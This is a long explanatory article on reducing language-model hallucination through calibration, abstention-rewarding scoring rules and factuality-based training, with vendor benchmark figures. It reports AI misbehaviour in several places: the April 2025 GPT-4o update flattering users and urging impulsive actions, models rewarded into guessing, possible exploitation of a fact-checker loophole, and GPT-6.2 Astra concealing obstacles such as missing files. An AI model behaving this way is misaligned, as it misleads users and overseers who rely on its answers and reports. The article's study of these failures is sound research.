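Dual-Align reduced the ECE of the tuned Llama 3.1 8B from 10.8% to 2.9%, compared with 7.8% for DACA and 1.5% for temperature scaling with known answers. For Qwen2.5 14B, it reduced the ECE from 16.7% to 2.4%, almost matching the 2.3% for temperature scaling with known answers. Kadavath and colleagues had warned about heavier reinforcement learning, but on multiple-choice questions, at least, one well-chosen temperature still removed most of the error in these two much newer models.

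Some methods improve calibration by changing the model itself. In *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models*, Xiao, Hou and colleagues (2025) attribute overconfidence to preference collapse, in which a tuned model gives nearly all its probability to the preferred kind of answer. They found that further fine-tuning on knowledge from a particular field reduced this overconfidence.

Xiao and colleagues describe a range in which fine-tuning can restore calibration without making the model worse at its task. Fine-tuning further for better performance takes a model out of that range. For such models, they add a penalty on calibration error to the training loss, which keeps the error low. To use either method, an organisation needs access to the model's parameters and suitable data, and it would have to check that the training had not damaged anything else.

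The cheapest fix follows from the finding about who appears to have given an answer. An application can put the model's answer in a new message, as if the user had proposed it, and ask how likely it is to be right. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found that this brought some tuned models' calibration error close to that of their base models, and occasionally below it. The method requires an extra request for each answer and often leaves considerable overconfidence, as the totals well above 100% show.

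Kadavath and colleagues also found that base models judged a short answer more accurately when the prompt included several of their own alternative answers to the same question. The benefit was smaller for long answers.

Long answers are a problem for all these repairs, because a biography may contain thirty claims that each deserve a different level of confidence. Band, Li and colleagues (2024) point out in *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations* that temperature scaling and similar methods work only for classification or short outputs. They instead trained a model to state its confidence in the text.

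## Training a model to say only what it knows

A chat model could avoid many hallucinations without learning any new facts if it answered only when it was likely to be right. Base models already have some of the information needed to do this, since their confidence on short questions roughly matches their accuracy. But human rankings do little to reward a model for using that information. Several research teams have therefore replaced or supplemented the rankings with rewards that depend on whether a statement is true. These rewards have reduced false statements far more than ordinary preference tuning, partly because the models abstain more often or write less.

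### Schulman's argument

In his talk *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), John Schulman argued that imitating human answers is not enough to prevent hallucination. Schulman co-founded OpenAI and helped to invent proximal policy optimisation, the usual algorithm for RLHF.

Suppose a contractor writes a training answer that names the director of an obscure film. If the model learned the name during base training, the example trains it to report what it knows, but otherwise it trains the model to supply a plausible name. The contractor can't tell which is happening, so writing more accurate answers doesn't solve the problem. A contractor who writes "I don't know" may also train the model to withhold something it knows.

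Reinforcement learning trains a model on answers it writes itself, and the reward can depend on whether those answers are true. Schulman proposed penalising made-up answers more than admissions of ignorance. The model could then learn to abstain when it is uncertain, provided that it represents its uncertainty internally.

Rankings are poorly suited to this. The Decoder, a technology news site, pointed out in its account of Schulman's views that OpenAI's reward model predicted which of two answers was better but gave no useful signal of how much better or more correct it was. The size of the difference matters because it determines when a model should guess. Write R, A and W for the rewards for a right answer, an abstention and a wrong answer. A model with probability p of being right earns pR + (1 − p)W on average by answering, so answering pays when:

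p > (A − W) / (R − W)

Suppose a model scores 1 point for a right answer and 0 for abstaining, and loses points for a wrong answer. Whether the penalty is 1 point or 9, a right answer ranks above abstaining, which ranks above a wrong answer. But to maximise its expected score, the model should answer only when its chance of being right is above 50% with the 1-point penalty, or above 90% with the 9-point penalty.

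When a reward model is trained on rankings, the gaps between its scores reflect how consistently raters prefer one answer to another. Suppose 95% of raters prefer a right answer to an abstention, and 73% prefer an abstention to a wrong answer. Under the Bradley–Terry rule, the gaps are about 3 points and 1 point, so a chat model scores higher on average by answering whenever its chance of being right is above 1/(3 + 1), or 25%. If most raters overlook the error and prefer the wrong answer to an abstention, the chat model scores higher by always answering. Crowdworkers miss most factual errors and dislike refusals, so ordinary rankings can easily reward guessing.

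### Fine-tuning on unfamiliar facts

If the first half of Schulman's argument is right, supervised fine-tuning on facts a model doesn't know will make it hallucinate more. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, found that it does, although hallucinations can become less common at first. Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, reproduced the result and looked for the cause.

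Kaplan and colleagues asked a model each question 20 times, with different sample questions in the prompt. They treated a fact as known if the model gave it consistently and as unknown if it never did. They then fine-tuned the model, a 1.5-billion-parameter version of Qwen 2.5, on 8,000 known and 8,000 unknown facts, and tested it on known facts that were not in the training set.

Accuracy on those other facts peaked at 93% within the first two passes through the data, while the model was learning the question-and-answer format. As the model then learned the unknown facts, accuracy fell to 78%. When the team left the unknown facts out, accuracy ended at 96%, so the unknown facts caused the decline, not fine-tuning itself.

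This supports Schulman's prediction, but Kaplan and colleagues doubt his explanation. They trained the model to place invented cities in real countries. Some cities had names built from pieces of real ones, such as "Bergadena", and others had random codes. If the damage came from learning to answer without knowledge, both kinds of name should do similar harm. With a million invented cities, however, the realistic names lowered accuracy on real cities by 39 points, and the codes by at most 4. In a test with 10,000 cities, partly realistic names did an intermediate amount of harm.

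The team attributes this to interference. The model represents "Bergadena" and "Milan" in similar ways, so training it to place Bergadena in Greece also shifts its answer for Milan towards Greece. A random code has little in common with Milan, so training the model on one does not shift its answer for Milan.

There is good evidence that interference was a cause of the errors in this experiment, but Schulman was concerned with a somewhat different kind of error, in which a model answers questions it never knew the answer to. Here, the model could answer every test question before fine-tuning, so a wrong answer meant that it had lost a fact. FLAME's biographies are closer to Schulman's case, since training on search-assisted text led the model to make many more false claims about people. Both mechanisms may well operate in the same model.

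Kaplan and colleagues tested two ways to prevent the forgetting. The first was to train only the attention layers, which carry information between the words of a text. The model then learned the format but only 1% of the unknown facts, and it still got 93% of the other known facts right. The second, called self-distillation, adds a penalty when the model's output drifts from an earlier snapshot's, much like the KL penalty in RLHF. It reduced the fall in accuracy from 15 points to 2, and the model learned nearly as many new facts as in ordinary fine-tuning.

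Self-distillation and attention-only training also worked when the training data was 15,000 examples from the Alpaca instruction data. Accuracy on known facts was 82.0% before training. It fell to 79.5% after ordinary fine-tuning, but rose to 85.2% with self-distillation and 86.0% with attention-only training. An automated judge rated self-distillation slightly above ordinary fine-tuning for general quality, and attention-only training a few points below. Both methods help a model keep its knowledge, but they don't train it to abstain when it doesn't know the answer.

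### Why guessing pays

Kalai and colleagues blame accuracy-only scoring for much of the guessing that persists through the later stages of training. Under this scoring, a wrong answer scores no worse than "I don't know", so a guess is worthwhile at any level of confidence. A birthday picked at random, for example, has a 1 in 365 chance of earning the point.

Kalai and colleagues (2025) examined ten widely used benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, grades answers from 1 to 10, and its instructions suggest that "I don't know" could score below a fair answer containing hallucinations. Developers choose training data, methods and finished models partly by such scores, so the incentive to guess can affect a model even if nobody trains it on the tests.

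Their remedy is to give 1 point for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and a penalty of t/(1 − t) for a wrong answer, where t is the confidence that the tester wants the model to have before it answers. For a model with probability p of being right, answering then pays when:

p − (1 − p) · t/(1 − t) > 0

Multiplying by 1 − t gives p(1 − t) > (1 − p)t, which simplifies to p > t. With t at 0.75, the penalty is 0.75/0.25, or 3 points. A model that is 80% sure gains 0.2 points on average by answering, and one that is 70% sure loses 0.2. (The 2025 paper gives the penalty at this threshold as 2, but that is a slip, and the 2026 version has 3.)

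Penalising wrong answers is not new, since exams such as the American SAT used to deduct marks for them. Kalai and colleagues add that the question should state the penalty, so that the model can adjust to it. They also want existing benchmarks to adopt the rule, because developers pay less attention to specialised hallucination tests. A good model would then answer exactly when its chance of being right exceeded the stated threshold. Testers could check this by comparing its right and wrong answers at several thresholds, without asking it how confident it is.

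In a 2026 paper, Kalai and colleagues tested how scoring affects whether a simple method of reducing hallucinations seems worth adopting. A model answered each of 4,326 short factual questions twice and abstained if its two answers disagreed. This lowered GPT-5's accuracy from 49% to 42%, so a developer judging by accuracy would have rejected the method. But it raised the net score, which subtracts wrong answers from right ones, from 5 to 28 points per 100 questions.

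The team then added the scoring rule to each question. When wrong answers carried no penalty, they had the model choose the better of its two answers instead of abstaining. GPT-5's accuracy now rose from 50% to 51%, and its score with a 1-point penalty rose from 18 to 30. The other three commercial models also did better with the method at every penalty.

However, stating the penalty did not by itself make the models careful enough. With penalties of 3 and 9 points and no consistency check, all four models scored below zero, so they would have done better by abstaining on every question. Kalai and colleagues also acknowledge that users rarely state a threshold. A chat model therefore needs a sensible default threshold, which has to come from training.

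### Correcting preference pairs

The smallest change to ordinary preference tuning is to choose the training pairs by accuracy. FactTune, which Tian and colleagues introduced in 2023, ranks a model's answers by how factual they are and trains the model to prefer the more factual ones. FLAME also chooses its second set of pairs by accuracy.

Chaduvula, Radwan and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning*, keep the existing preferences except where they conflict with the facts. Their method, F-DPO, has four steps:

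1. GPT-4o-mini marks answers from a collection of about 80,000 preference pairs as factual or hallucinated. Both people and models had judged the original pairs.
2. Another set of pairs comes from a model that inserts plausible falsehoods into correct answers.
3. If the preferred answer in a pair is hallucinated and the rejected one is factual, the team swaps them. An elaborate answer naming Sydney as Australia's capital would lose to a plain "Canberra".
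4. The model trains on the resulting 45,000 pairs with a modified DPO loss, which gives extra weight to pairs where only the chosen answer is factual.

The ordinary DPO loss is −log σ(βm), where m measures how much more the tuned model favours the chosen answer than the starting model did. For pairs with one factual and one hallucinated answer, F-DPO changes the loss to −log σ(β(m − λ)) and sets λ to 100. With β at 0.1, once m reaches 50, the ordinary DPO loss is so close to zero that it barely pushes the two answers further apart, while F-DPO still pushes them apart at nearly full strength.

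Chaduvula and colleagues tested seven models that had already been tuned to follow instructions. GPT-4o-mini gave each answer a factuality score out of 10, and any answer below 5 counted as a hallucination:

| Model | Before | After ordinary DPO | After F-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 14B | 7.2% | 8.0% | 0.8% |
| Qwen3 8B | 42.4% | 30.2% | 8.4% |
| Qwen2 7B | 18.2% | 23.8% | 8.2% |
| Llama 3 8B | 25.8% | 29.0% | 15.4% |
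| Llama 3.2 1B | 43.2% | 40.0% | 30.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 7.2% | 9.2% | 6.8% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 9.8% | 14.2% | 11.6% |

Ordinary DPO raised the hallucination rate in five of the seven models. F-DPO lowered it in every model except Gemma 2 2B, and its rate was lower than ordinary DPO's in all seven.

GPT-4o-mini both labelled the training data and marked the test, so the models may partly have learned to produce answers that GPT-4o-mini rates well. TruthfulQA's multiple-choice questions provide a check that doesn't depend on its ratings. On the version with one correct option, Qwen2.5 14B improved from 50.0% to 58.5%. This gain is real but proportionally much smaller than the fall from 7.2% to 0.8%.

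### Giving abstention its own reward

Preference pairs show a model which of two answers is better, but they don't set a confidence threshold for answering. *TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2026) sets one directly by giving a reward of 1 for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer. Answering then has a higher expected reward than abstaining, by the formula above, when the model is more than 50% likely to be right.

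The training algorithm, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), has the model write several answers to each question and compares them with one another:

advantage = (answer's reward − group's average reward) / group's standard deviation

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If a group contains one abstention and three wrong answers, the average reward is −0.75, so the abstention has an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong answer about −0.6. In a group with one abstention, two right answers and one wrong answer, the abstention's advantage is −0.3. Abstaining therefore becomes more likely on questions the model usually gets wrong and less likely on those it usually gets right.

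If the reward were −1 for both abstentions and wrong answers, all four answers in the first group would get the same reward, so the model would learn nothing from that group. In the second group, it would learn to avoid abstentions as strongly as wrong answers.

Wei and colleagues compared this reward with other kinds of training on four sets of factual questions. These are the averages for the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B, without access to any documents:

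| Training | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original chat model | 32.1% | 53.1% | 14.8% |
| SFT on correct answers | 24.8% | 75.2% | 0% |
| RLHF | 20.7% | 57.8% | 21.5% |
| R-Tuning | 19.9% | 33.5% | 46.6% |
| Reward of 1 if right, −1 otherwise | 36.7% | 63.3% | 0% |
| TruthRL | 31.0% | 20.5% | 48.5% |

TruthRL removed more than half of the original model's wrong answers and only about one right answer per 100 questions. The model trained with the two-valued reward gave the most right answers, so it would rank first on a leaderboard based on accuracy, but it never abstained and was wrong more often than before training.

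To compare TruthRL with R-Tuning, the team sampled 256 answers to each training question and, if none was right, fine-tuned the R-Tuning model to reply "I don't know". The two models abstained about equally often, but TruthRL's got 11 more questions right per 100, so it was much better at choosing when to abstain.

Only TruthRL's model gave more right answers than wrong ones. With a 1-point penalty for each wrong answer, each of the others would have scored higher by refusing every question. TruthRL's model was still overconfident on MuSiQue, the hardest of the four sets, where it answered 8% of questions correctly and 16% incorrectly.

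RLHF made this model give fewer right answers and more wrong ones. When the prompt included retrieved documents, however, RLHF raised right answers from 37.7% to 42.9% and cut wrong ones from 54.1% to 49.6%. TruthRL again did better, with 44.4% right and 18.8% wrong.

### Checking whole answers against the web

The reward for a long answer has to cover many claims. One option is to reward the fraction of claims that are correct, but this gives partial credit to answers that contain false claims. An answer with nine true claims and one false one scores 0.9, and adding ten easy true claims raises the score to 0.95 without correcting the false one.

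*Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* removes the partial credit. An answer scores 1 if a checker finds nothing in it that contradicts the retrieved documents, and 0 otherwise. For each training prompt, the team collected up to ten web pages in advance through Google and discarded prompts with fewer than three. During training, a search component picks the eight passages most relevant to the model's answer, and a larger model checks the whole answer against them at once. This was two to four times as fast as splitting the answer into claims and checking each one.

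Training with an all-or-nothing reward cut the share of wrong claims in Qwen3 8B's long answers from 76.2% to 45.8%. The share fell to 51.7% with a reward based on the fraction of correct claims, and to 66.9% with DPO on pairs chosen for accuracy. The fractional reward also lowered the model's score on a general test of answer quality by 22.8%, compared with 1.4% for the all-or-nothing reward. On two sets of short questions, the all-or-nothing reward cut wrong answers by 44.4% and 21.7%, because the model declined to answer more often.

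For short questions, this reward gives abstaining the same score as a right answer. A model trained only to maximise this reward would therefore refuse everything, but the penalty for drifting from the starting model discourages that. Suppose the starting model answers correctly 40% of the time, answers wrongly 50% of the time, and abstains 10% of the time. By the formula for the optimum of RLHF, strong tuning would remove the wrong answers and keep the other two in their original ratio, giving 80% right answers and 20% abstentions. On a new question, the model can't remove the wrong answers because it can't identify them, so how often it abstains depends on how readily it abstained before tuning and on when training stops.

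Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning*, chose a much smaller reward for abstaining. The thresholds for short questions follow from the same formula in every case:

| Scoring rule | Right | Abstain | Wrong | Answering pays above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary accuracy | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| Wang and colleagues | 1 | 0.1 | 0 | 10% |
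| Wei and colleagues | 1 | 0 | −1 | 50% |
| Kalai and colleagues, with t at 0.75 | 1 | 0 | −3 | 75% |
| *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* | 1 | 1 | 0 | Never, without the drift penalty |

Setting these numbers means deciding how much an error matters, which depends on the use. For example, a 10% threshold is reasonable for a pub quiz but would be reckless for questions about drug doses.

### Rewarding honest confidence

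Instead of fixing a threshold in advance, a developer can train the model to report its confidence and let the user decide. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) take this approach in *Beyond Binary Rewards*. The model gives an answer and a confidence q between 0 and 1, and its reward is:

reward = c − (q − c)²

Here c is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The second term is the Brier score of a single answer.

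If an answer has probability p of being right, the model earns the highest average reward, p², by reporting a confidence q equal to p. For an answer that is right 60% of the time, it earns 0.36 on average by reporting 60% confidence, 0.26 by reporting 92%, and 0.20 by reporting 100%. Since p² rises with p, the model also does best by giving the answer most likely to be right, so this reward doesn't make it trade accuracy for honesty.

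Other penalties for misplaced confidence can give a model a higher reward for a false answer than for its best guess. Under log loss, for example, a model whose best guess was 20% likely to be right would earn −0.30 on average by giving that guess with 20% confidence. It could earn 0 by giving an answer certain to be wrong and reporting zero confidence. The Brier score removes this incentive because its penalty can never exceed 1.

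An accurate confidence estimate is useful only if the user sees it and acts on it. A user who ignores a stated confidence of 20% is no better off than if the model had guessed without giving one, whereas declining to answer can't mislead anyone.

### What human rankings and fact checks each contribute

InstructGPT improved over its SFT version on TruthfulQA because of human rankings, with no fact-checker supplying the reward. F-DPO, TruthRL and the all-or-nothing web check achieved their large reductions in hallucination by using checked facts. In TruthRL's comparison without documents, RLHF left the Llama model with more wrong answers than it started with, while a reward based on checking the answers removed most of them.

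F-DPO's results for Qwen3 8B roughly separate the effect of ordinary preferences from that of factuality labels. Ordinary preferences cut the model's hallucination rate by 12 points, and factuality labels cut it by a further 22 points. Models had judged some of the preference pairs, so human judgment can't account for all of the 12 points. In five of the other six models, ordinary preferences made hallucination worse, so any improvement there came from the labels.

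These three experiments started with models that their developers had already tuned for conversation. Reinforcement learning can only reinforce an answer that the model sometimes gives, so the fact checks relied on this earlier tuning, which had taught the models to answer questions and, occasionally, to say "I don't know". The results therefore show what fact checks add to a chat model, but they don't show that a developer could do without human preferences.

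### Saying less

If each claim is 97% likely to be true, an answer with 10 independent claims has no errors 74% of the time, and one with 30 has none only 40% of the time. A reward for error-free answers therefore favours short answers, even when a longer one would be more useful.

Wang and colleagues tried to counter this by deducting up to 0.2 points from answers with little information. In the example, even the full deduction isn't enough, because the short answer would still average 0.54, compared with 0.40 for the long one.

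Their results show the same tendency. The table gives the approximate number of claims per answer for Qwen3 4B, calculated from the paper's averages:

| Test | Right claims, before | Right claims, after | Wrong claims, before | Wrong claims, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies | 4.8 | 6.1 | 11.8 | 1.9 |
| General topics | 20.3 | 14.3 | 2.3 | 0.4 |
| Questions about a supplied text | 7.1 | 3.9 | 1.4 | 0.3 |

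Training improved answers on biographies by any standard. On general topics, where 90% of the claims were already correct, it left each answer with six fewer correct claims and two fewer wrong ones. Many readers would consider that a bad trade. A second model, MiMo 7B, also lost correct claims on all three tests, though only a few on biographies.

One of the paper's main measures counts an answer as accurate if it contains no false claims, so refusals count as accurate. Qwen3 4B's score on biographies rose from 5% to 44%, but the model had learned to refuse about 30% of the requests, so most of the answers counted as accurate were probably refusals.

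On short questions, MiMo also learned to decline to answer before it learned to answer better. Its wrong answers fell sharply in the first 40 training steps, while its accuracy barely changed. Accuracy rose only after the error rate had levelled off. A developer who stopped training early would get a model that declined to answer more often but gave hardly any more correct answers.

Training a model to say only what it knows need not shorten its answers. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* reports that its models made nearly as many correct claims as before and far fewer false ones. It kept the penalty for drifting from the starting model, whereas Wang and colleagues removed that penalty. This may explain part of the difference, but the two projects also used different prompts and checkers, and neither tested the penalty's effect on length separately.

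### Mistakes by the fact-checker

All these rewards depend on a checker, usually another language model, which can accept false answers and reject true ones. With an accurate checker, TruthRL's reward favours answering over abstaining only when the model is more than 50% confident. If the checker accepts 30% of wrong answers as right, that threshold falls to 29%. If it accepts half of them, guessing always has a higher expected reward than abstaining, so the reward encourages the guessing it was meant to discourage.

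A checker that rejects true answers discourages the model from answering, and heavier penalties make this worse. If an accepted answer earns 1 point, a rejected one loses 9 and declining to answer earns 0, a checker that rejects one true answer in ten gives the model an average reward of 0 even when it is certain and correct, so it gains nothing by answering. A developer who wants the model to answer only when it is at least 90% confident therefore needs a checker that almost never rejects a true answer.

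These mistakes become more likely as answers get longer. A claim-by-claim checker that wrongly rejects 2% of true claims would pass a flawless 10-claim answer 82% of the time, but a flawless 30-claim answer only 55% of the time. Training would then reward the model for writing less, even if it never made an error.

The web check in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* looks only for contradictions. This reduces false rejections, because a true claim passes even if the documents don't mention it, but it also lets through invented claims that the documents don't mention. The check is therefore weakest on obscure subjects, where models hallucinate most. Wrong claims still fell substantially in the final tests, which were stricter and required a source to support each claim. The loophole evidently did not ruin the training, although longer or more intensive training might lead the model to exploit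 it further.

### Rewarding only the final answer

Reasoning models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers often train them by rewarding only the final answer. In *The Hallucination Dilemma*, Li and Ng (2025) compared six pairs of models on three tests, including TruthfulQA, and found that the reasoning models hallucinated more than their ordinary counterparts. On 200 questions that DeepSeek-V3 had answered correctly and its reasoning counterpart, DeepSeek-R1, had not, most of R1's errors came from a false step in the reasoning.

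The comparison is weaker evidence about reinforcement learning than it seems. In four of the six pairs, the reasoning model was trained by supervised fine-tuning to imitate R1's written reasoning. Only R1 and QwQ-32B had been through large-scale reinforcement learning themselves, and their training also differed from their counterparts' in other ways.

Li and Ng attribute the problem to how little information the reward carries. If a model has a 1% chance of answering a hard question correctly, all eight attempts in a group will be wrong 92% of the time. Every attempt then gets the same reward, and the model learns nothing from them. When an attempt does succeed, training reinforces everything in it, including any false steps that led to the right answer. A model that always gives the same wrong answer may never receive a signal to change.

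This explains why training can fail to remove errors, but it explains less well why training would add them. The incentive to guess is a more direct explanation. When Wei and colleagues rewarded only right answers, their Llama model stopped abstaining altogether. Its accuracy improved, but its wrong answers also rose, from 53% to 63%.

Li and Ng propose checking the reasoning as well. Their method compares each sentence with a source and scores it 1 if the source supports it, −1 if the source contradicts it and 0 if it does neither. It adds the average score to the reward for the final answer. A right answer with two supported sentences, one neutral and one contradicted would receive 1 + (1 + 1 + 0 − 1)/4, or 1.25. The method also reverses the training signal for individual sentences where necessary, so that a false step in a right answer becomes less likely and a true step in a wrong answer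 becomes more likely. In their experiments with Qwen and Llama models, the method reduced hallucination and improved mathematical reasoning.

Wang and colleagues had less success when they checked every claim in the model's reasoning. Checking every claim helped on questions about a supplied text but made answers on general topics worse, and it needed a lot of computing. They suspect that the checker mistook tentative ideas, which the model later corrected, for final claims. They ended up having the model summarise its reasoning and checking only the summary.

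## What can be said of the assistants people use

The leading assistants answer more factual questions correctly than they did a few years ago, but outsiders can't tell how much of the improvement came from human rankings. A new release often has a different base model, and its developer may also have changed the training data, the rewards, the search tool and the system prompt (standing instructions that the model receives before the user's first message). The finished product's error rate is useful for choosing an assistant, but it reflects all of these changes together, and developers seldom publish results for each stage of training.

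### Too many changes at once

GPT-4 scored 19 points higher than GPT-3.5 on OpenAI's internal factual tests. OpenAI had tuned both GPT-4 and ChatGPT's GPT-3.5 models with RLHF, so the gap doesn't measure the effect of using RLHF.

The base model had also improved. According to the *GPT-4 Technical Report*, GPT-4 scored 86.4% on MMLU before RLHF, while GPT-3.5 scored 70.0%. MMLU is different from OpenAI's factual tests, so one can't subtract GPT-4's lead on MMLU from its lead on those tests. Still, a base model that knew so much more would probably have done better on both, and RLHF barely changed GPT-4's exam scores. OpenAI withheld the model's size, training data and training method, citing competition and safety, so nobody outside the company could separate the effect of RLHF from that of the better base model.

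The problem has become harder since then, because reinforcement learning no longer means training on human preferences alone. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI explains that its rewards reflect whether answers are correct, helpful, safe and in line with its written rules for model behaviour, as well as whether users like them. If a model makes fewer errors after this stage, the reward for correctness may be the reason. That is quite plausible, because rewards based on fact checks have reduced errors in research models much more than ordinary preferences have.

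Model size is another possible cause. xAI's Grok 4 led an independent test of factual accuracy in November 2025. Artificial Analysis (2025), which runs the test, suggested that the model's size might explain the result, since Elon Musk had just said it had 3 trillion parameters. OpenAI's announcement of its September 2026 flagship model, *GPT-6 Astra*, credits years of work on "pre-training, reinforcement learning, and alignment" together.

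Some improvements in accuracy need no training. In FLAME's pilot study, search alone made a base model's biographies much more accurate. If a vendor added search and a new round of preference tuning in the same release, its customers would see only the combined effect.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

An update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT became, by accident, the closest thing to a public test of human feedback in a deployed product. OpenAI rolled it out on April 24 and 25, 2025, when ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users. The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers, along with changes to the model's memory of users and fresher training data.

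The new version flattered people and, according to OpenAI, also validated doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company called the answers "overly supportive but disingenuous" and said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. In a longer account a few days later, it said the changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

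A made-up example shows how this can happen without anyone deciding to reward flattery. Suppose an agreeable answer scores 1 point lower than a frank one on the main signal and 2 points higher on users' ratings. If the main signal has 90% of the weight and users' ratings have the rest, the agreeable answer scores 0.7 points lower overall. If the main signal's weight drops to 60%, the agreeable answer scores 0.2 points higher, and training starts to favour it.

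Before releasing the update, OpenAI ran automated tests, which generally looked good, and an A/B test, in which a small group of users tried the new version and seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but they had not been told to look for sycophancy, and OpenAI had no release test for it. The company went with the users' reaction and launched the update.

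The A/B test was poorly suited to catching this fault. It counted thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences and usage, so it largely measured whether people liked the answers, and the new reward had trained the model to give answers people liked. Checking whether the answers were true or sensible would have been a more independent test. OpenAI tested for hallucination, but mainly to track progress and not to block a launch. It has since promised to treat hallucination, deception and personality problems as possible reasons to hold back a release.

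By Sunday, April 27, the company could see that something was wrong. It changed the system prompt that night to limit the damage, then began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours.

The episode is good evidence that users' approval can push a model towards agreeing with them, as studies of preference data would suggest. It is weaker evidence about RLHF in general, because OpenAI believes the other changes may have contributed, and a thumbs-up from a user who chose to click is different from a paid rater's ranking of several answers. The main reward signal had also been working against sycophancy. OpenAI doesn't explain what that signal consisted of, so it may have included human rankings.

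We can learn very little about factual errors from the episode. Neither statement gives an error rate for the version before or after the update. A model that praises a reckless plan fails the user, but may not say anything false. Confirming a user's mistaken belief is a factual error, and the statements don't show how often that happened.

### What the makers report

In the same month, OpenAI's system card for two reasoning models, o3 and o4-mini, gave results that attracted a lot of attention. A system card is the safety report a developer publishes with a model. The test, PersonQA, asks about facts concerning public figures. The last column below assumes that both published rates are shares of all questions:

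| Model | Right | Wrong | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1 (the earlier model) | 47% | 16% | 37% |
| o3 | 59% | 33% | 8% |
| o4-mini | 36% | 48% | 16% |

Compared with o1, o3 got 12 more questions right per 100 and 17 more wrong. OpenAI observed that o3 made more claims overall, both true and false, and said more research was needed to understand why. Human rankings are not the obvious cause. A research model stopped abstaining altogether when it was rewarded only for right answers, and something similar could have happened with o3, but OpenAI's system card doesn't establish whether it did.

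Later models did better, although on different tests. On short factual questions, gpt-5-thinking-mini gave far fewer wrong answers than o4-mini, mostly by abstaining more. The news site Aigazine summarised the results in OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), which used prompts resembling ordinary ChatGPT conversations:

| Model | Wrong claims | Answers with a major error |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Thinking | 1.1% | 7.3% |
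| GPT-5.1 Thinking | 1.5% | 8.8% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 0.8% | 5.8% |

Aigazine describes this as a fall of roughly 30 to 40%. Measured from GPT-5, the fall is only 27% for claims and 21% for answers, because GPT-5.1 had been worse than GPT-5. The drop from o3's 33% to GPT-5.2's 0.8% is even less informative, because the first figure is a rate per difficult question and the second is a rate per claim in everyday conversation.

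OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra on conversations in which users of its earlier models had reported a factual error. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that it made substantially fewer errors than GPT-5.6 Sol, especially at the fastest settings, but warns that error rates on these conversations are far higher than in normal use.

Choosing questions this way can also make the newer model look better than it is. Suppose two models each get 10% of prompts wrong, independently of each other. On a test containing only prompts the older model got wrong, the older model scores 0% if it repeats its mistakes, while the newer one scores about 90%. The real bias is probably much smaller, because the conversations came from several models and a model doesn't always repeat an error. But the test would still show some improvement even if the overall error rate had stayed the same.

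One of OpenAI's tests gives a model a task that needs a web search while the search tool is broken. GPT-5.6 Sol failed to admit this ten times as often as GPT-6 Astra, but the next release, GPT-6.2 Astra, got worse on at least one kind of honesty. With search broken, the rate of made-up answers through OpenAI's programming interface rose from 7.6% to 23.0%. The model also concealed obstacles such as missing files 22.3% of the time, up from 11.1%. The GPT-6.2 Astra figures come from *跑分狂飙，实测翻车，刚发的GPT-6.2暴露了OpenAI的软肋* (2026), by the Chinese technology outlet 极客公园 (GeekPark), which draws on OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026). Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026) notes that OpenAI lists the concealment of known obstacles among the card's main findings, although both GPT-6.2 models performed much like GPT-6 Astra on most other alignment tests.

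Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos Preview, which preceded Claude Fable 5.2, reports errors and abstentions separately. According to *Honesty & Hallucinations*, an online digest of the card, the model answered 12.1% of questions wrongly on a multilingual test of facts and replied "Unsure" to 55.2%, so it answered at most about a third correctly. On a separate test whose questions contained false premises, it responded honestly 80% of the time, compared with 76% for Claude Opus 4.6.

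### Independent tests that count abstentions

Tests by outsiders make it easier to compare companies, because every model is given the same questions. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced a test of 6,000 questions on 42 topics, drawn from academic and industry sources. A model's net score is the percentage it gets right minus the percentage it gets wrong, so declining to answer loses no points.

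The test's "hallucination rate" is easy to misread. It is the share of wrong answers among the questions that the model did not get right:

hallucination rate = wrong answers / (all questions − right answers)

The results of three earlier models show how this works. The wrong and unanswered shares follow from the accuracy and net scores that Artificial Analysis published at different times, so they are approximate:

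| Model | Right | Wrong | Unanswered or partly right | Net score | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 55% | 22% | 23% | 33 | 49% |
| GPT-5.5 | 57% | 37% | 6% | 20 | 86% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 67% | 24% | 9% | 43 | 73% |

GPT-5.5 got slightly more questions right than Gemini 3.1 Pro, but it also got 15 more wrong per 100. Claude Fable 5.1 had a much higher hallucination rate than Gemini, but gave only about two more wrong answers per 100 questions because it answered more questions correctly.

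In November 2026, 极客公园 reported hallucination rates of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra, up from 50% for its predecessor, and 55% for the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol. The rates for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Hydrogen were 11% and 8%. The rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model didn't get right, so 59% doesn't mean that most of Astra's answers are wrong. If Astra got 75% of all questions right, it would get about 15% wrong, and if it got 60% right, it would get about 24% wrong.

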